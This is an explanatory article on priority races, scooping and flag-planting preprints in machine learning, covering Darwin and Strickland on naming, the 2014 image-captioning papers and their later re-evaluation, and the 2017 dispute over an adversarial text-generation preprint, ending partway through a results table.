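# Racing to publish first: priority, scooping and flag-planting papers in machine learning and computer vision

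## Priority, scooping and preprints in machine learning

In science, priority is the credit for being first to make a result public. Even when two teams independently reach the same finding within weeks of each other, most of the prizes and citations, and often the name of the discovery, go to the team that published first. This gives researchers a reason to race. A team is "scooped" when another team publishes the same result first. The scoop penalty is what the scooped team loses in publication, journal rank, citations or career. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measured this penalty in structural biology.

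Researchers in machine learning and computer vision usually claim priority by posting their work on a public server that records the date. These papers are called preprints because they are posted before peer review. The worry is that people who must be first will publish before doing the work properly.

### An old complaint

That worry is much older than computers. In the 1840s, a zoologist who described a new species had his name permanently attached to it, as in *Corvus frugilegus* Linn., the rook, which Linnaeus named. Charles Darwin, who was then classifying barnacles, called this "a direct premium to hasty work, to naming instead of describing" in a letter to the botanist Joseph Hooker on 6 October 1848. On 29 January 1849, he complained to Hugh Strickland, a naturalist who had helped draw up the British rules for naming animals, that every genus of barnacle had half a dozen names but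 nobody had carefully described a single species in any of them. Two or three lines on a few outward features were enough to earn this credit. Darwin proposed dropping the first describer's name and citing a good later description instead.

Strickland replied two days later. He restated the objection as "a premium on hasty & careless work" and granted that it was probably right. But he would not give up the rule that the oldest name wins. He argued that the date of a description is a fact, while its quality is a matter of opinion. If the best description won, someone with better instruments would claim the name again in twenty years, and the scramble would never end. He also thought the rule was fair to obscure people. One of the names Darwin wanted to pass over came from a German author, whom Strickland pictured as a poor village doctor in Pomerania, publishing in a magazine of which perhaps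 a hundred copies existed.

Darwin gave way on the naming rule and adopted the oldest name, *Conchoderma*, for barnacles that the best-known authors called *Otion* and *Cineras*. Neither he nor Strickland tried to measure how much bad work the custom caused. Strickland refused Darwin's alternative because people can agree on a date much more easily than on which of two papers is better, and that reason applies in any field.

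### Why scientists fight over priority, and why the rule may be useful

The sociologist Robert Merton offered the standard explanation of priority disputes in his 1957 paper *Priorities in Scientific Discovery*. According to *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2021), he was puzzled that otherwise dignified and reserved people fought so bitterly whenever someone else claimed the same discovery. Merton looked for the cause in the institutions of science. Scientists who publish a finding let anybody use it but keep the recognition, such as a law or disease named after them, a Nobel Prize, a seat in an academy or a place in the histories. They come to see that recognition as their property, so a rival who claims it looks to them like a thief.

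Economists have since argued that the priority rule is useful. The best-known version of the argument is in *Toward a new economics of science* (Dasgupta and David, 1994), which David later restated for a general audience in *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"* (2003). A university can check that a researcher comes to the laboratory and gives lectures, but it cannot see how hard or how well the researcher is thinking. So it pays a basic salary for the visible work and rewards the rest by results. A mine owner will pay as much for the second ton of coal as for the first, but a second paper that exactly repeats the first is worth far less. The reward therefore has to go to whoever was early, and a researcher can prove that only by publishing. This gives researchers a selfish reason to do what society wants, which is to disclose findings quickly so that others can check and use them. David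 concedes that repeating a finding has some value as a test of its reliability, and that the same rewards make researchers compete when they ought to cooperate.

The philosopher Michael Strevens offered a different defence in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), which treats the rule as a way of spreading researchers over problems. If everyone who contributed got an equal reward, they would all crowd into the most promising approach. When only the first to succeed gets a reward, a newcomer to a crowded approach has little chance of being first, so some researchers will do better to try a less promising approach with fewer rivals.

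*Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) uses a small model to show when entering a race is worthwhile for a scientist. Each scientist has some "scientific capital" (skill, staff, money), and their chance of winning equals their share of all the capital in the race. In the paper's example, the prize is worth 20. The race uses up 5 units' worth of other work, a loss the entrants share in proportion to their capital, and each entrant loses another 4 by entering. A scientist's expected gain is therefore 15 times their share, minus 4. Alice has 10 units of capital, Bob has 5 and Carol has 4. If Alice and Bob race, Alice can expect to gain 6 and Bob 1. If Carol joined them, her share would be 4/19 and she could expect to lose about 0.8, so she stays with her usual research.

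The model does not guarantee that the number of people who enter is the number society would want. Bergstrom and colleagues also found that letting scientists publish partial results can, in some cases, delay the full solution. Some scientists get credit for the easy stages and then leave, although they would have stayed to the end if only a full solution had counted.

These arguments and models are not based on data from real races, and their assumptions are open to challenge. Strevens's defence works best where a second success adds little. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, objects that this assumes first findings hold up when repeated, which research on replication gives reason to doubt. The objection matters a great deal for hasty work, because if the first paper is unreliable, the second team's careful version may be more valuable. The priority rule would still give that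 team almost no credit.

Rubin and Schneider dispute a different assumption, that credit goes to whoever was first. Individual scientists credit the person from whom they learned of an idea, which favours well-connected people. Their example from social science is the checkerboard model of segregation, in which individuals' mild preferences about their neighbours produce sharply divided neighbourhoods. Most people call it the Schelling model, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who went on to write a widely read book. But James Sakoda had developed a more general version in his dissertation some twenty years earlier, and published it in the same journal one issue before Schelling's. A researcher who wants priority therefore needs people to notice the work as well as a dated record of it.

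### Conference deadlines and the arXiv server

Computer science relies on conferences, whose programme committees do most of the peer review, while most sciences publish mainly in journals that take submissions all year. The largest general conferences in machine learning are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and the main ones in computer vision are CVPR, ICCV and ECCV. Each edition has a single submission deadline. CVPR's usually falls in November, authors receive decisions around the end of February, and the conference meets in June. A team that finishes its experiments in December has missed the CVPR deadline and must wait for another conference with a suitable subject and deadline.

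Many papers go through this cycle more than once. The top conferences have in recent years accepted roughly a quarter of their submissions, and researchers revise rejected papers and submit them elsewhere. Reviewers also require a paper to contain something new, as well as being correct and well supported. According to *Everyone Else Does It* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), authors have to show that their results are state of the art and that they were the first to propose the idea. A paper that was new in November may therefore no longer look new the following autumn, at its second or third conference, even if its authors have improved it.

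The arXiv server lets authors make a paper public without waiting for peer review. Staff and volunteer moderators give each manuscript a basic screening, which is not peer review, and the paper usually appears within a few days with a public date. Authors can post before they submit to a conference, during review, or after a decision, although some conferences have limited this to protect anonymous review. They can also post new versions later. arXiv keeps the old versions and their dates, and the paper's listing still shows when the first one arrived.

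Preprint versioning affects priority because a team can post a thin first version, add most of the experiments four months later, and keep the original date at the head of the listing. To see what the team had shown on that date, readers have to open the first version and compare it with the latest one.

### Flag-planting papers and honest early preprints

A flag-planting paper is an early, often unfinished or thinly evaluated paper that its authors post mainly to claim an idea before others do. The name comes from explorers who planted a flag on a coast and claimed the land behind it. Readers cannot see the authors' motive, but they can compare a paper's claims with its evidence. An early date is not enough to identify a flag-planting paper, because careful researchers post early too.

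A team might have a new method for estimating distances from a single photograph, tested only on one small collection of indoor pictures. In an honest early preprint, the team would describe the method in enough detail for others to try it, make clear that the result applies to indoor pictures, and list the comparisons it had not yet made. In a flag-planting paper, the team would report the same experiment but claim in the title and abstract to have the first general solution to the problem. It might also leave out the baselines, the simpler or older methods that readers would want to compare with the new one. If the method later turned out to work outdoors, the team would claim to have had it first, even though another team had shown that it worked there.

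This is close to Darwin's distinction between naming and describing. Under Strickland's version of priority, the first description could be brief, but it counted only if it left no doubt about which species the author meant. An idea in machine learning has no specimen to check it against, and a vague enough claim can cover a lot of later work.

Flag-planting is not always easy to identify. A short paper with a proof and no experiments may be complete as it stands. A team may also overstate its results out of enthusiasm rather than strategy, though the effect on whoever comes second is much the same. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that about 77% of computer science preprints on arXiv eventually appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, so the server is not mainly a place for abandoned claims. The estimate doesn't measure how finished those papers were when they were first posted.

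### What computing researchers say about preprints

Zhou and colleagues interviewed 15 people to learn why computing researchers post preprints. Each interview lasted about an hour and combined prepared questions with follow-ups on what came up. Eight of the participants worked in AI, four in human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers) and three in both. Seven were PhD students and five were professors; the others were a master's student, a postdoctoral researcher and a software engineer. Two members of the team then coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes.

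Visibility was the most common reason for preprinting, mentioned by thirteen of the fifteen participants. Conferences now publish so many papers at once that a single one is easily overlooked, and one PhD student recommended posting before the conference, when people still have the energy to read. Another PhD student explained that people writing papers now will cite whatever work is already available, and he likened arXiv to insurance against losing those citations. Nine participants described preprinting as the norm in their community. Job seekers wanted something to show employers while a paper was still under review. Eleven participants also complained about the quality or strictness of peer review, and seven about how long it took.

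The fear of being scooped recurs in these answers. One participant, a PhD student in AI with five years' experience, said that waiting for acceptance could take a year or more, and that other researchers might publish his idea in the meantime. The pace had also affected his choice of problems. He said that researchers could once spend a year on a good problem, defining it properly and making the work solid, but that people now have to look for low-hanging fruit, and "You should either choose to give them up or do it fast." He also said that arXiv contained a lot of overclaiming and incomplete work.

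His account is the study's clearest statement that racing produces hasty papers, but it is one person's impression. The sample is small and leans towards PhD students, who are under particular pressure to publish, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it reflects people with strong opinions on the subject. Ten participants worried about quality control on preprint servers, but most of the fifteen thought that neither preprints nor peer-reviewed papers were better by default. The interviews are good evidence of why people in AI and human-computer interaction post early, but only a comparison of the papers themselves could show whether posting early makes them worse.

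Some researchers fear that posting a preprint will hand their idea to faster rivals. Zhou and colleagues point to research that found little evidence of this. They stress that a date-stamped preprint protects its authors, because it proves what they had and when. One participant, a PhD student who works on language processing, recalled two very similar papers that appeared on arXiv two days apart. He thought that if either team had held its paper back for a conference decision, the other would have scooped it. Instead, both had a public record of independent work.

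Individual researchers have good reason to post early, whether or not they are careful. But once most teams post as soon as they can, the race ends the day a paper reaches arXiv, months before any reviewer has read it. A team that spends another two months on baselines knows that a rival may post first. The student who advised doing it fast had posted his own papers to establish a date before somebody else did.

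## Image captioning in 2014: many labs publish the same idea at once

Between October and December 2014, seven teams published papers on getting a computer to describe a photograph in a sentence. Most of them had arrived at the same solution, which joins a neural network that recognises objects to another that produces text. The case helps show whether racing leads to hasty work, because the papers were so alike and several teams went back in 2015 to test the systems much more carefully.

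### October to December 2014

The first paper, *Explain Images with Multimodal Recurrent Neural Networks* (2014), came in October from Baidu, the Chinese search company, and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). It used a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of earlier items. Mao, Xu and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had yet built one into a deep network that handled both pictures and text.

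Most of the others followed in November, around the CVPR submission deadline on Friday 14 November. arXiv numbers papers in the order they arrive, and the first of the November papers was the University of Toronto's *Unifying Visual-Semantic Embeddings with Multimodal Neural Language Models* (Kiros, Salakhutdinov and Zemel, 2014). It was followed by Berkeley's *Long-term Recurrent Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition and Description* (Donahue, Hendricks and colleagues, 2014), Google's *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014), Microsoft's *From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back* (Fang, Deng and colleagues, 2014) and finally *Learning a Recurrent Visual Representation for Image Caption Generation* (Chen and Zitnick, 2014). Zitnick also co-wrote the Microsoft paper. Stanford's *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions* (Karpathy and Li, 2014)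 was on the group's website in November and reached arXiv in December.

Google and Stanford announced their systems separately on the same Monday, 17 November. Karpathy told Motherboard, a technology news site, that until very recently he had not heard of Google's project or the many similar ones. At Microsoft, about a dozen interns and researchers had started work on captioning that summer. Microsoft's John Platt listed five rival papers in a blog post from the same week, *Rapid Progress in Automatic Image Captioning*. He wrote that an idea is sometimes "in the air", and he thought that many of the groups had been aiming for the CVPR deadline.

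Some of his readers were unhappy. CVPR uses double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names, and the authors had just publicly announced their papers. "Goodbye double blind", one reader commented. Another found it odd to create hype around papers before anyone had reviewed them.

In *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning*, Devlin, Gupta and colleagues (2015) attribute the surge in captioning papers partly to new learning techniques and partly to large new collections of captioned photographs. The largest collection, COCO, which Microsoft sponsored and released in 2014, had 82,783 training photographs with five human captions each. Researchers had also just shown that a pair of recurrent networks could translate between languages, and applying a similar method to images was an obvious next step for anyone who followed both computer vision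 and translation.

### How the systems worked

The shared method has two parts. The first is a convolutional neural network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 object categories. Researchers then remove the final layer, which names the category, and use the output of the layer before it. In AlexNet, which made this approach popular in 2012, that output is a list of 4,096 numbers. Photographs with similar content tend to give similar lists.

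The second part is the recurrent network, which turns the list into words. It starts with the picture's numbers and a marker that opens the sentence, and gives a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The program picks a likely word, say "A", and feeds it back in. The network now gives new probabilities for the second word, and the program might pick "man". It carries on until the likeliest next item is a marker that ends the sentence. The probability of the whole caption is the product of these steps:

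p(caption | image) = p(word 1 | image) × p(word 2 | image, word 1) × p(word 3 | image, words 1 and 2) × …

The researchers train the networks to make this product as large as possible for the captions that people wrote. When the finished system captions a new photograph, it usually keeps several promising partial sentences at each step instead of just one. This is called beam search, and the number it keeps is the beam size.

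Vinyals and colleagues described their system as a machine translation system with one change. They replaced the recurrent network that encodes the source sentence with a convolutional network that encodes the image. Kiros and colleagues also treated captioning as translation.

The differences between the recurrent systems were small. Mao and colleagues and Donahue and colleagues fed in the image features at every word. Vinyals and colleagues fed them in once, at the start, because repeating them gave worse results. Karpathy and Li also fed them in once, but used a simpler recurrent network and added a method for matching phrases to regions of the picture. Microsoft's system differed more. It detected likely words in parts of the image, used an older kind of language model to arrange them into 500 candidate sentences, and ranked the candidates by how well they matched the picture.

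### Why readers could not compare the scores

Most of the papers reported BLEU, a score borrowed from machine translation. BLEU measures how many of the runs of one to four words in a machine's caption also occur in captions that people wrote for the same photograph. BLEU-1 counts single words and BLEU-4 counts runs of up to four, so BLEU-4 scores are lower. The table gives early scores on a scale of 0 to 100. Karpathy and Li collected the figures for Berkeley, Google, and Chen and Zitnick from their rivals' preprints.

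| Team | Posted | Method and image network | Photo collections for captioning | Score for generated captions | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues (Baidu, UCLA) | October | Recurrent; AlexNet | IAPR TC-12, Flickr8k, Flickr30k | BLEU-1 of 58 on Flickr8k and 55 on Flickr30k | Extended version at ICLR 2015 |
| Kiros and colleagues (Toronto) | November | Picture and sentence in a shared space, separate language model; AlexNet and VGG | Flickr8k, Flickr30k | None; ranking tests and 800 sample captions | Preprint |
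| Donahue and colleagues (Berkeley) | November | Recurrent; AlexNet type | Flickr30k, COCO | BLEU-1 of 62.8 on COCO | CVPR 2015 |
| Vinyals and colleagues (Google) | November | Recurrent; GoogLeNet | Pascal, Flickr8k, Flickr30k, SBU, COCO | BLEU-4 of 24.6 on COCO | CVPR 2015 |
| Fang and colleagues (Microsoft) | November | Word detection, then sentence, then ranking; AlexNet | COCO, Pascal | BLEU-4 of 21.1 on COCO | CVPR 2015 |
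| Chen and Zitnick | November | Recurrent | Flickr8k, Flickr30k, COCO | BLEU-4 of 19.0 on COCO | CVPR 2015 |
| Karpathy and Li (Stanford) | Website in November, arXiv in December | Recurrent; VGG | Flickr8k, Flickr30k, COCO | BLEU-4 of 23.0 on COCO | CVPR 2015 |

Google appears to be ahead on COCO, but the column does not support that conclusion, or any other ranking.

One problem was that the systems used different image networks. VGG and GoogLeNet, both from 2014, were much better at recognising objects than the two-year-old AlexNet. Karpathy and Li wrote that the Berkeley and Baidu models seemed to work worse than their own, but that this was probably due in large part to AlexNet. Later measurements support this. Replacing AlexNet with VGG raised the BLEU score of Fang and colleagues' system from 23.3 to 25.7. A similar swap by Donahue and colleagues added 0.13 to their system's score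 of 0.76 on CIDEr, which gives more weight to rarer, more descriptive phrases.

The teams also tested on different photographs. The captions for COCO's official test set were not public, so each team made its own test set from the public data. Vinyals and colleagues held back 4,000 random images from the validation set, Fang and colleagues used half of the validation set (about 20,000 images), and Karpathy and Li reported scores on 1,000 images.

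The papers also scored captions differently. Mao and colleagues followed an earlier paper in making each generated caption as long as the human one before calculating BLEU. Fang and colleagues compared each caption with four human captions, while Karpathy and Li used five. BLEU is very sensitive to the number of human captions, because each extra one adds phrases that the generated caption can match. Microsoft's system later scored 29.1 against five human captions per photograph and 56.7 against forty.

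The papers still made strong claims. Vinyals and colleagues reported a BLEU-1 of 59 on the Pascal photographs, up from a previous best of 25, though they conceded that much of the gain arguably came simply from using deep image features. They called Mao and colleagues' model "very similar" to theirs and credited their better results to a more powerful recurrent network and the way they fed in the image. But they had also used a newer image network, so the comparison could not show which change mattered.

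In *Show and Tell: Lessons learned from the 2015 MSCOCO Image Captioning Challenge*, Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016) at Google listed the improvements they had made since submitting their first paper. These added about 8 points of BLEU-4, more than the gap between the highest and lowest COCO scores in the table. A better image network, which had not existed in November, accounted for 2 points. But another 2 came from changing the beam size to 3, which they could have tested before submitting the first paper, when they tried only 1 and 20.

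A few days of extra experiments could have found that. Donahue and colleagues at Berkeley similarly raised their CIDEr score on the official test from 0.891 to 0.934 by changing only how they chose the final sentence, using the same trained network. Both examples show that the differences between the rival papers were smaller than the effect of routine tuning. They don't prove that the CVPR deadline was to blame, since every paper leaves something untried.

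### What careful testing found in 2015

The COCO organisers set up an evaluation server because teams had been using different test sets. Teams submitted captions for 40,775 photographs, and the server scored them all with the same code against human captions that the teams could not see. Devlin, Gupta and colleagues collected the results in spring 2015, by which time most teams had improved their systems. The scores below use five human captions per photograph. The table includes *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015), a follow-up from Montreal and Toronto that appeared in February and lets the network focus on one part of the picture at a time.

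| Captions from | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 29.1 | 0.912 |
| Copying from similar photographs | 27.9 | 0.886 |
| Baidu and UCLA, extended version | 27.9 | 0.819 |
| Berkeley | 27.7 | 0.869 |
| Google | 27.2 | 0.834 |
| *Show, Attend and Tell* | 26.8 | 0.850 |
| Toronto | 26.0 | 0.740 |
| Stanford | 22.4 | 0.674 |
| People | 21.7 | 0.854 |

The systems' scores were close. Baidu and UCLA's updated model, which Mao and his co-authors described in *Deep Captioning with Multimodal Recurrent Neural Networks (m-RNN)* (2014), was slightly ahead of Google's on BLEU-4 and slightly behind on CIDEr. Google no longer had the large lead it had reported over the October version.

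The second row is more embarrassing for the field. It is a baseline by Devlin, Gupta and colleagues that reuses captions from the training set. For each new photograph, it finds the 50 to 200 most similar training photographs, pools all their captions, and picks the one that overlaps most, on average, with the others. It came second on CIDEr, ahead of six of the seven systems that generate sentences, and tied for second on BLEU-4 with Baidu and UCLA's system.

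One reason is that the generating systems also copied heavily. Vinyals and colleagues found that 80% of their model's best captions appeared word for word in the training data. The figure was 60% for Karpathy and Li's system and about 34% for Berkeley's. Test photographs also resembled training photographs closely enough for a borrowed caption to fit. When Devlin, Gupta and colleagues sorted the test images by their similarity to the training set, copying beat Microsoft's system on the most familiar images and lost to it on the most unusual ones. Captioning unfamiliar scenes was supposed to be the main advantage of generating sentences, but an average over the whole test set hides this difference.

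In *Language Models for Image Captioning: The Quirks and What Works* (2015), another group, led by Jacob Devlin, compared Microsoft's language model with a recurrent one. They gave both the same image network, so that any difference had to come from the language model. Combining the two approaches set a new record on BLEU, but human judges did not find the captions any better.

Automatic scores repeatedly disagreed with human opinion. In the table, people come last on BLEU-4. Platt had already reported in November that Microsoft's system beat humans on BLEU, by 21.05 to 19.32, and told readers to take this with "a gigantic boulder of salt". His example shows why BLEU underrates human captions. For one photograph the system wrote "A cat sitting on top of a bed", while a person described somebody sitting on the bed behind an open laptop as the cat looked on. The human caption is better, but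 BLEU gives higher scores to common phrases that other captions are likely to share.

Microsoft's team asked people to compare each machine caption with a human one. The judges rated the machine's caption as equal or better for 23.3% of images, and for 34.0% when the system used the VGG network. Devlin, Gupta and colleagues ran the same test on their copied captions. One version had a BLEU score of 26.0, against 25.7 for Microsoft's system, but judges rated its captions as equal to or better than the human ones for only 27.6% of images. So generating new sentences had an advantage over copying that did not show up in BLEU, the score most of the papers had relied on.

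The organisers also held a competition, which finished at a CVPR workshop in June 2015. Human judges decided the result, and Google and Microsoft tied for first place. The judges rated 27.3% of Google's captions, 26.8% of Microsoft's and 63.8% of those written by people as equal to or better than a human caption. Under BLEU, the human captions would have placed 13th out of 16.

Of the November papers, Toronto's reported its results in the way that was least competitive and most useful to other teams. Kiros and colleagues doubted that automatic scores matched human judgement, so they reported no BLEU scores for generated captions and released 800 sample captions. Vinyals and colleagues calculated the missing scores from Toronto's output, and Donahue and colleagues used the released captions in a comparison with human raters.

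### Who got the credit

The race did not stop any of the labs from publishing. Five of the seven papers appeared at CVPR 2015, although they addressed the same problem and four of them used much the same method. Baidu and UCLA published their extended paper at ICLR 2015. Only the Toronto preprint's venue is unclear. Most of the later captioning papers cite it as a preprint, while Google's 2016 article lists it in a computational linguistics journal. The preprint's three authors also co-wrote *Show, Attend and Tell*, which added a new idea and was accepted at ICML 2015 even though it appeared about three months after the rush.

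Coming second therefore did little to stop teams that finished within days of each other from publishing. The shared deadline probably helped, because most of the CVPR papers had already been submitted when the rival papers became public. This evidence leaves out any group that was halfway through the same project in November, saw the preprints and gave up, since such a group would have left no paper to count.

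Baidu and UCLA posted first, by about a month, but did not get the most recognition. Other researchers acknowledged their lead, and Donahue and colleagues, for instance, listed the Baidu and UCLA model as prior work and Google's and Stanford's as contemporaneous. But Motherboard's article was about Google and Stanford, and mentioned Baidu only as a company interested in the technology. Seven months later, Microsoft Research's *Recent progress on language and vision* (2015) described the shared method as the approach "Google and others adopted". This fits Rubin and Schneider's argument that people credit whoever they learned an idea from.

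Citation totals are a poor measure of who gained the most. Berkeley's paper also covers video, so many people cite it for reasons unrelated to captions, and citations of the Baidu and UCLA model are split between its October and December papers. Judging by press coverage, the competition and how rivals talked about the method, Google gained the most. Its paper was the fourth to appear, but Google had a company blog and a famous name as well as a strong system.

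### An arXiv moderator's example of flag-planting

In June 2020, Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University and an arXiv moderator, discussed arXiv with three other researchers in a conversation published by AIhub (2020). He said the server had a problem with flag-planting papers, which authors post early to claim an idea. His example was "a whole flurry of papers on writing captions for images", which all the big labs had posted within a week of each other. He dated this to two years earlier, but the description fits November 2014.

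Dietterich was roughly right about the timing. The Berkeley, Google and Microsoft papers appeared close together, though Baidu's had come out a month earlier. But the papers may not have been flag-planting. Authors who have just submitted to the same conference have an obvious reason to post in the same week. Most of the papers also had full experiments on several datasets, and CVPR's reviewers accepted five of them. Their weakness was that their evidence could not support their claims to outperform rivals.

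arXiv's moderators would have had trouble catching that. Dietterich explained that they check whether authors have chosen suitable subject categories, while software looks for plagiarism. A paper has to make a scientific claim, offer some evidence for it and cite other work. When a submission looks unfinished, the moderators ask the authors to finish it and then submit it. They had recently been stricter about COVID-19, rejecting papers that claimed accuracy to four significant figures from a test on 100 chest X-rays. But a moderator reading Google's preprint in November 2014 would have seen a complete paper, and could not have known that a different beam size was worth 2 points.

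Dietterich thought arXiv's speed had been tremendously productive and did not want it to slow down. But he said that even famous researchers' papers are still rough when they first submit them, and that he preferred to get reviewers' comments before posting his own. Sabine Hauert, a roboticist at the University of Bristol, works in a field where fewer researchers use arXiv. She had seen a press release about a robotics preprint that she thought was not good enough and that peer reviewers had almost rejected. By then, she said, those who had waited for peer review had already lost the race.

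## A 2017 dispute over hasty papers on text generation

Tom Dietterich's example of flag-planting was a group of captioning papers, most of which had full experiments. In June 2017, Yoav Goldberg, a language-processing researcher at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, made the same charge against a single preprint. He thought its authors had claimed the whole subject of text generation on very little evidence. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, replied by defending fast posting. Other researchers later measured how well the kind of method the preprint used worked, so it is possible to check who was right about the evidence.

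### What the paper did

The preprint, *Adversarial Generation of Natural Language*, came from MILA, an AI laboratory in Montreal. Rajeswar, Subramanian and colleagues (2017) wanted to train a text generator differently from ordinary language models. An ordinary model learns by predicting the next word in sentences that people wrote, so during training the preceding words are always real. When it generates text, it has to continue from its own words, and small mistakes can build up. Researchers call this mismatch between training and generation exposure bias.

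A generative adversarial network, or GAN, avoids the mismatch by training two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into samples, and the discriminator learns to distinguish those samples from real examples. Training then adjusts the generator to make its samples harder to distinguish. By 2017, GANs were producing impressive pictures.

Text is harder because training relies on small adjustments. A pixel can be made slightly lighter, and the discriminator's response shows whether that helped, but a word like "cat" can't be changed slightly. Earlier teams had avoided this problem with reinforcement learning, using the discriminator's output as a reward. Rajeswar and colleagues left out the step of choosing a word. At each position, the discriminator received the generator's probabilities for the entire vocabulary, perhaps 0.7 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog". For a real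 sentence, it received 1 for the actual word and 0 for every other word. This difference makes fakes easy to spot, so the team used a recent variant, the Wasserstein GAN, which still gives the generator useful guidance when the discriminator is nearly perfect.

Rajeswar and colleagues wrote that their technique was "identical" to one in a paper by Ishaan Gulrajani and others. They described that paper, which had reached arXiv about two months earlier, as parallel work. They offered a "more complete empirical investigation" of the technique, so their own paper's contribution depended heavily on the quality of its experiments.

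### How the team tested it

One experiment used an artificial grammar with 248 rules and a vocabulary of a few dozen words. The team trained generators on its sentences and checked what share of 1,280 generated sentences were grammatical. With five-word sentences, every version scored 94% or more. With eleven-word sentences, two of the older kinds of GAN scored zero, while the others scored between 96% and 99%. A harder version used seven-word sentences, a 2,000-word vocabulary and a grammar extracted from *Wall Street Journal* articles.

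The paper's claim to state-of-the-art results came from Chinese poetry. Rajeswar and colleagues had their generator write single lines of five or seven characters, which they scored with BLEU, the overlap score from the captioning papers, computed on characters instead of words. The generator scored 87.8 on five-character lines, against 76.2 for the best earlier GAN, and 67.0 against 55.2 on seven-character lines. They took the scores for an ordinary language model, 69.3 and 31.8, from an earlier paper.

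For English, they printed samples. Some are fine, such as "An opposition was growing in China", but others make no sense, such as "The town has Registration matched with unk and the citizens", where "unk" stands for a word outside the vocabulary. The paper described the sentences as realistic but included no ratings by human readers.

### Goldberg's objections and LeCun's reply

Goldberg published a post of about 3,500 words on Medium some ten days after the preprint appeared. Synced's news report *Deep Learning Paper Sparks Online Feud!* (2017) gives his main objections. He thought the title implied that the team had succeeded in generating natural language, when it had only found a slightly better trick for short sequences with small vocabularies. He also doubted that researchers should encourage a method whose generator has to put nearly all its probability on one word. He thought the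 artificial grammars did not resemble real language, and he mocked one of the paper's sample sentences, "what everything they take everything away from", as ungrammatical. In his view, the team should have asked someone who worked on language.

He also said he cared about this unreviewed paper because readers take preprints from a well-known laboratory seriously. He expected that everyone working on text generation or on GANs for text would now have to cite it, and that its authors would gain citations and standing from poor work.

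The objection to the title is fair, although the abstract was more modest. It acknowledged that GANs for text "still lag far behind likelihood based methods" (ordinary language models) and called the work a step towards generating language. Haste does not explain the title well, since a narrower one would have taken no longer to write.

The grammar tests are easier to defend. Fernando Pereira, a vice-president at Google, made fun of both sides in a satirical blog post, *A Computational Linguistic Farce* (2017). He pointed out that researchers had made real progress in reinforcement learning on Atari games, although Atari is not real life. The standard tests in language processing, built from business news and travel enquiries, were not real life either. On this view, an artificial grammar is a reasonable way to find out which kinds of GAN can handle eleven words, and the paper did find that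 out. Such a test can't show that a system writes good English. Pereira agreed with Goldberg about the wider problem, writing that researchers were using arXiv "to plant ever more flags" because publication venues were overflowing, and that "Sensible ways of evaluating GANs for text are even scarcer" than good tests for images.

LeCun answered on Facebook the next day. According to Synced, he said that research communities need time to develop a common language and adopt the best of each other's methods, and that Goldberg's reaction did not help. He also argued that posting on arXiv is a much more efficient way to do science than traditional publication.

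Goldberg's second post was milder, but he did not withdraw the criticism. He compared arXiv to the patent system, which he thought broadly reasonable, and papers with broad titles and weak evidence to patent trolling, which abuses that system. He and LeCun disagreed less about preprints than the headlines suggested, because LeCun was defending the speed of the system and Goldberg was objecting to how some people used it. Goldberg later wrote an analysis of preprints for the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main scholarly society.

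This case gives each of them some support. An expert publicly criticized the paper in detail within two weeks, and few conferences review papers that fast. But Goldberg based his criticism on reading the paper and had no measurements comparing its method with others. Readers who missed the argument could still judge the work only by the paper and MILA's reputation.

### Reviewed papers had the same faults

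Ehud Reiter, a specialist in natural language generation, thought the discussion focused too much on less prestigious venues. In a comment that he reposted as *Response to Goldberg's Blog on Deep Learning for NLG*, he described a talk he heard at NAACL 2016, a leading computational linguistics conference, which left him "absolutely horrified". The authors had used only BLEU to evaluate their system. One of their main training sets was the output of an older program that wrote text from hand-made rules, so the new system was learning to imitate the old one. The speaker did not know the earlier work on the problem. He claimed to beat the state of the art, but Reiter thought the texts looked "considerably worse than stuff we were producing 15 years ago".

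Reiter did not name the paper, and he acknowledged that its faults were perhaps less drastic than those Goldberg described. His account is one expert's memory of one talk, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. The MILA paper appeared at a workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics in August 2017. The published version, listed under Subramanian and colleagues, kept the title and the state-of-the-art claim.

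The weak tests were also older than the MILA preprint. In *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018), Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues traced them to SeqGAN, an earlier text GAN that used reinforcement learning. There was no agreed way to score free text, so SeqGAN's evaluation used a version of BLEU that checks the output against a whole collection of real text. A system that repeated one good sentence would get a perfect score. Several later papers copied this approach, including RankGAN, which passed peer review at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, in 2017.

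Preprints therefore can't be the main cause of the weak evaluation. The MILA team used the tests that reviewers in its field were accepting, and added some of its own. Racing to publish may have made the evaluation worse, because a team in a hurry is more likely to rely on existing tests, but nothing in this case measures that effect.

### What later measurement found

The closest test of the MILA method came a year later. Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018), in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, built several kinds of text GAN, including two that pass probabilities straight to the discriminator, as Gulrajani's and MILA's systems did. They trained every model on about 600,000 short English sentences. For each kind of model, they tried 100 combinations of settings and retrained the best one seven times from different random starting points, because a GAN can do well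 once by luck. Human raters, three per sentence, then scored 200 sentences from each model from 1 to 5 on how grammatical and understandable they were.

| Source of the sentences | BLEU-4 (0 to 100) | Human rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 4.27 |
| Best-rated GAN with reinforcement learning | 22.5 | 3.49 |
| Ordinary language model | 20.4 | 3.37 |
| GAN passing probabilities, convolutional | 8.0 | 1.88 |
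| GAN passing probabilities, recurrent | 19.7 | 1.40 |

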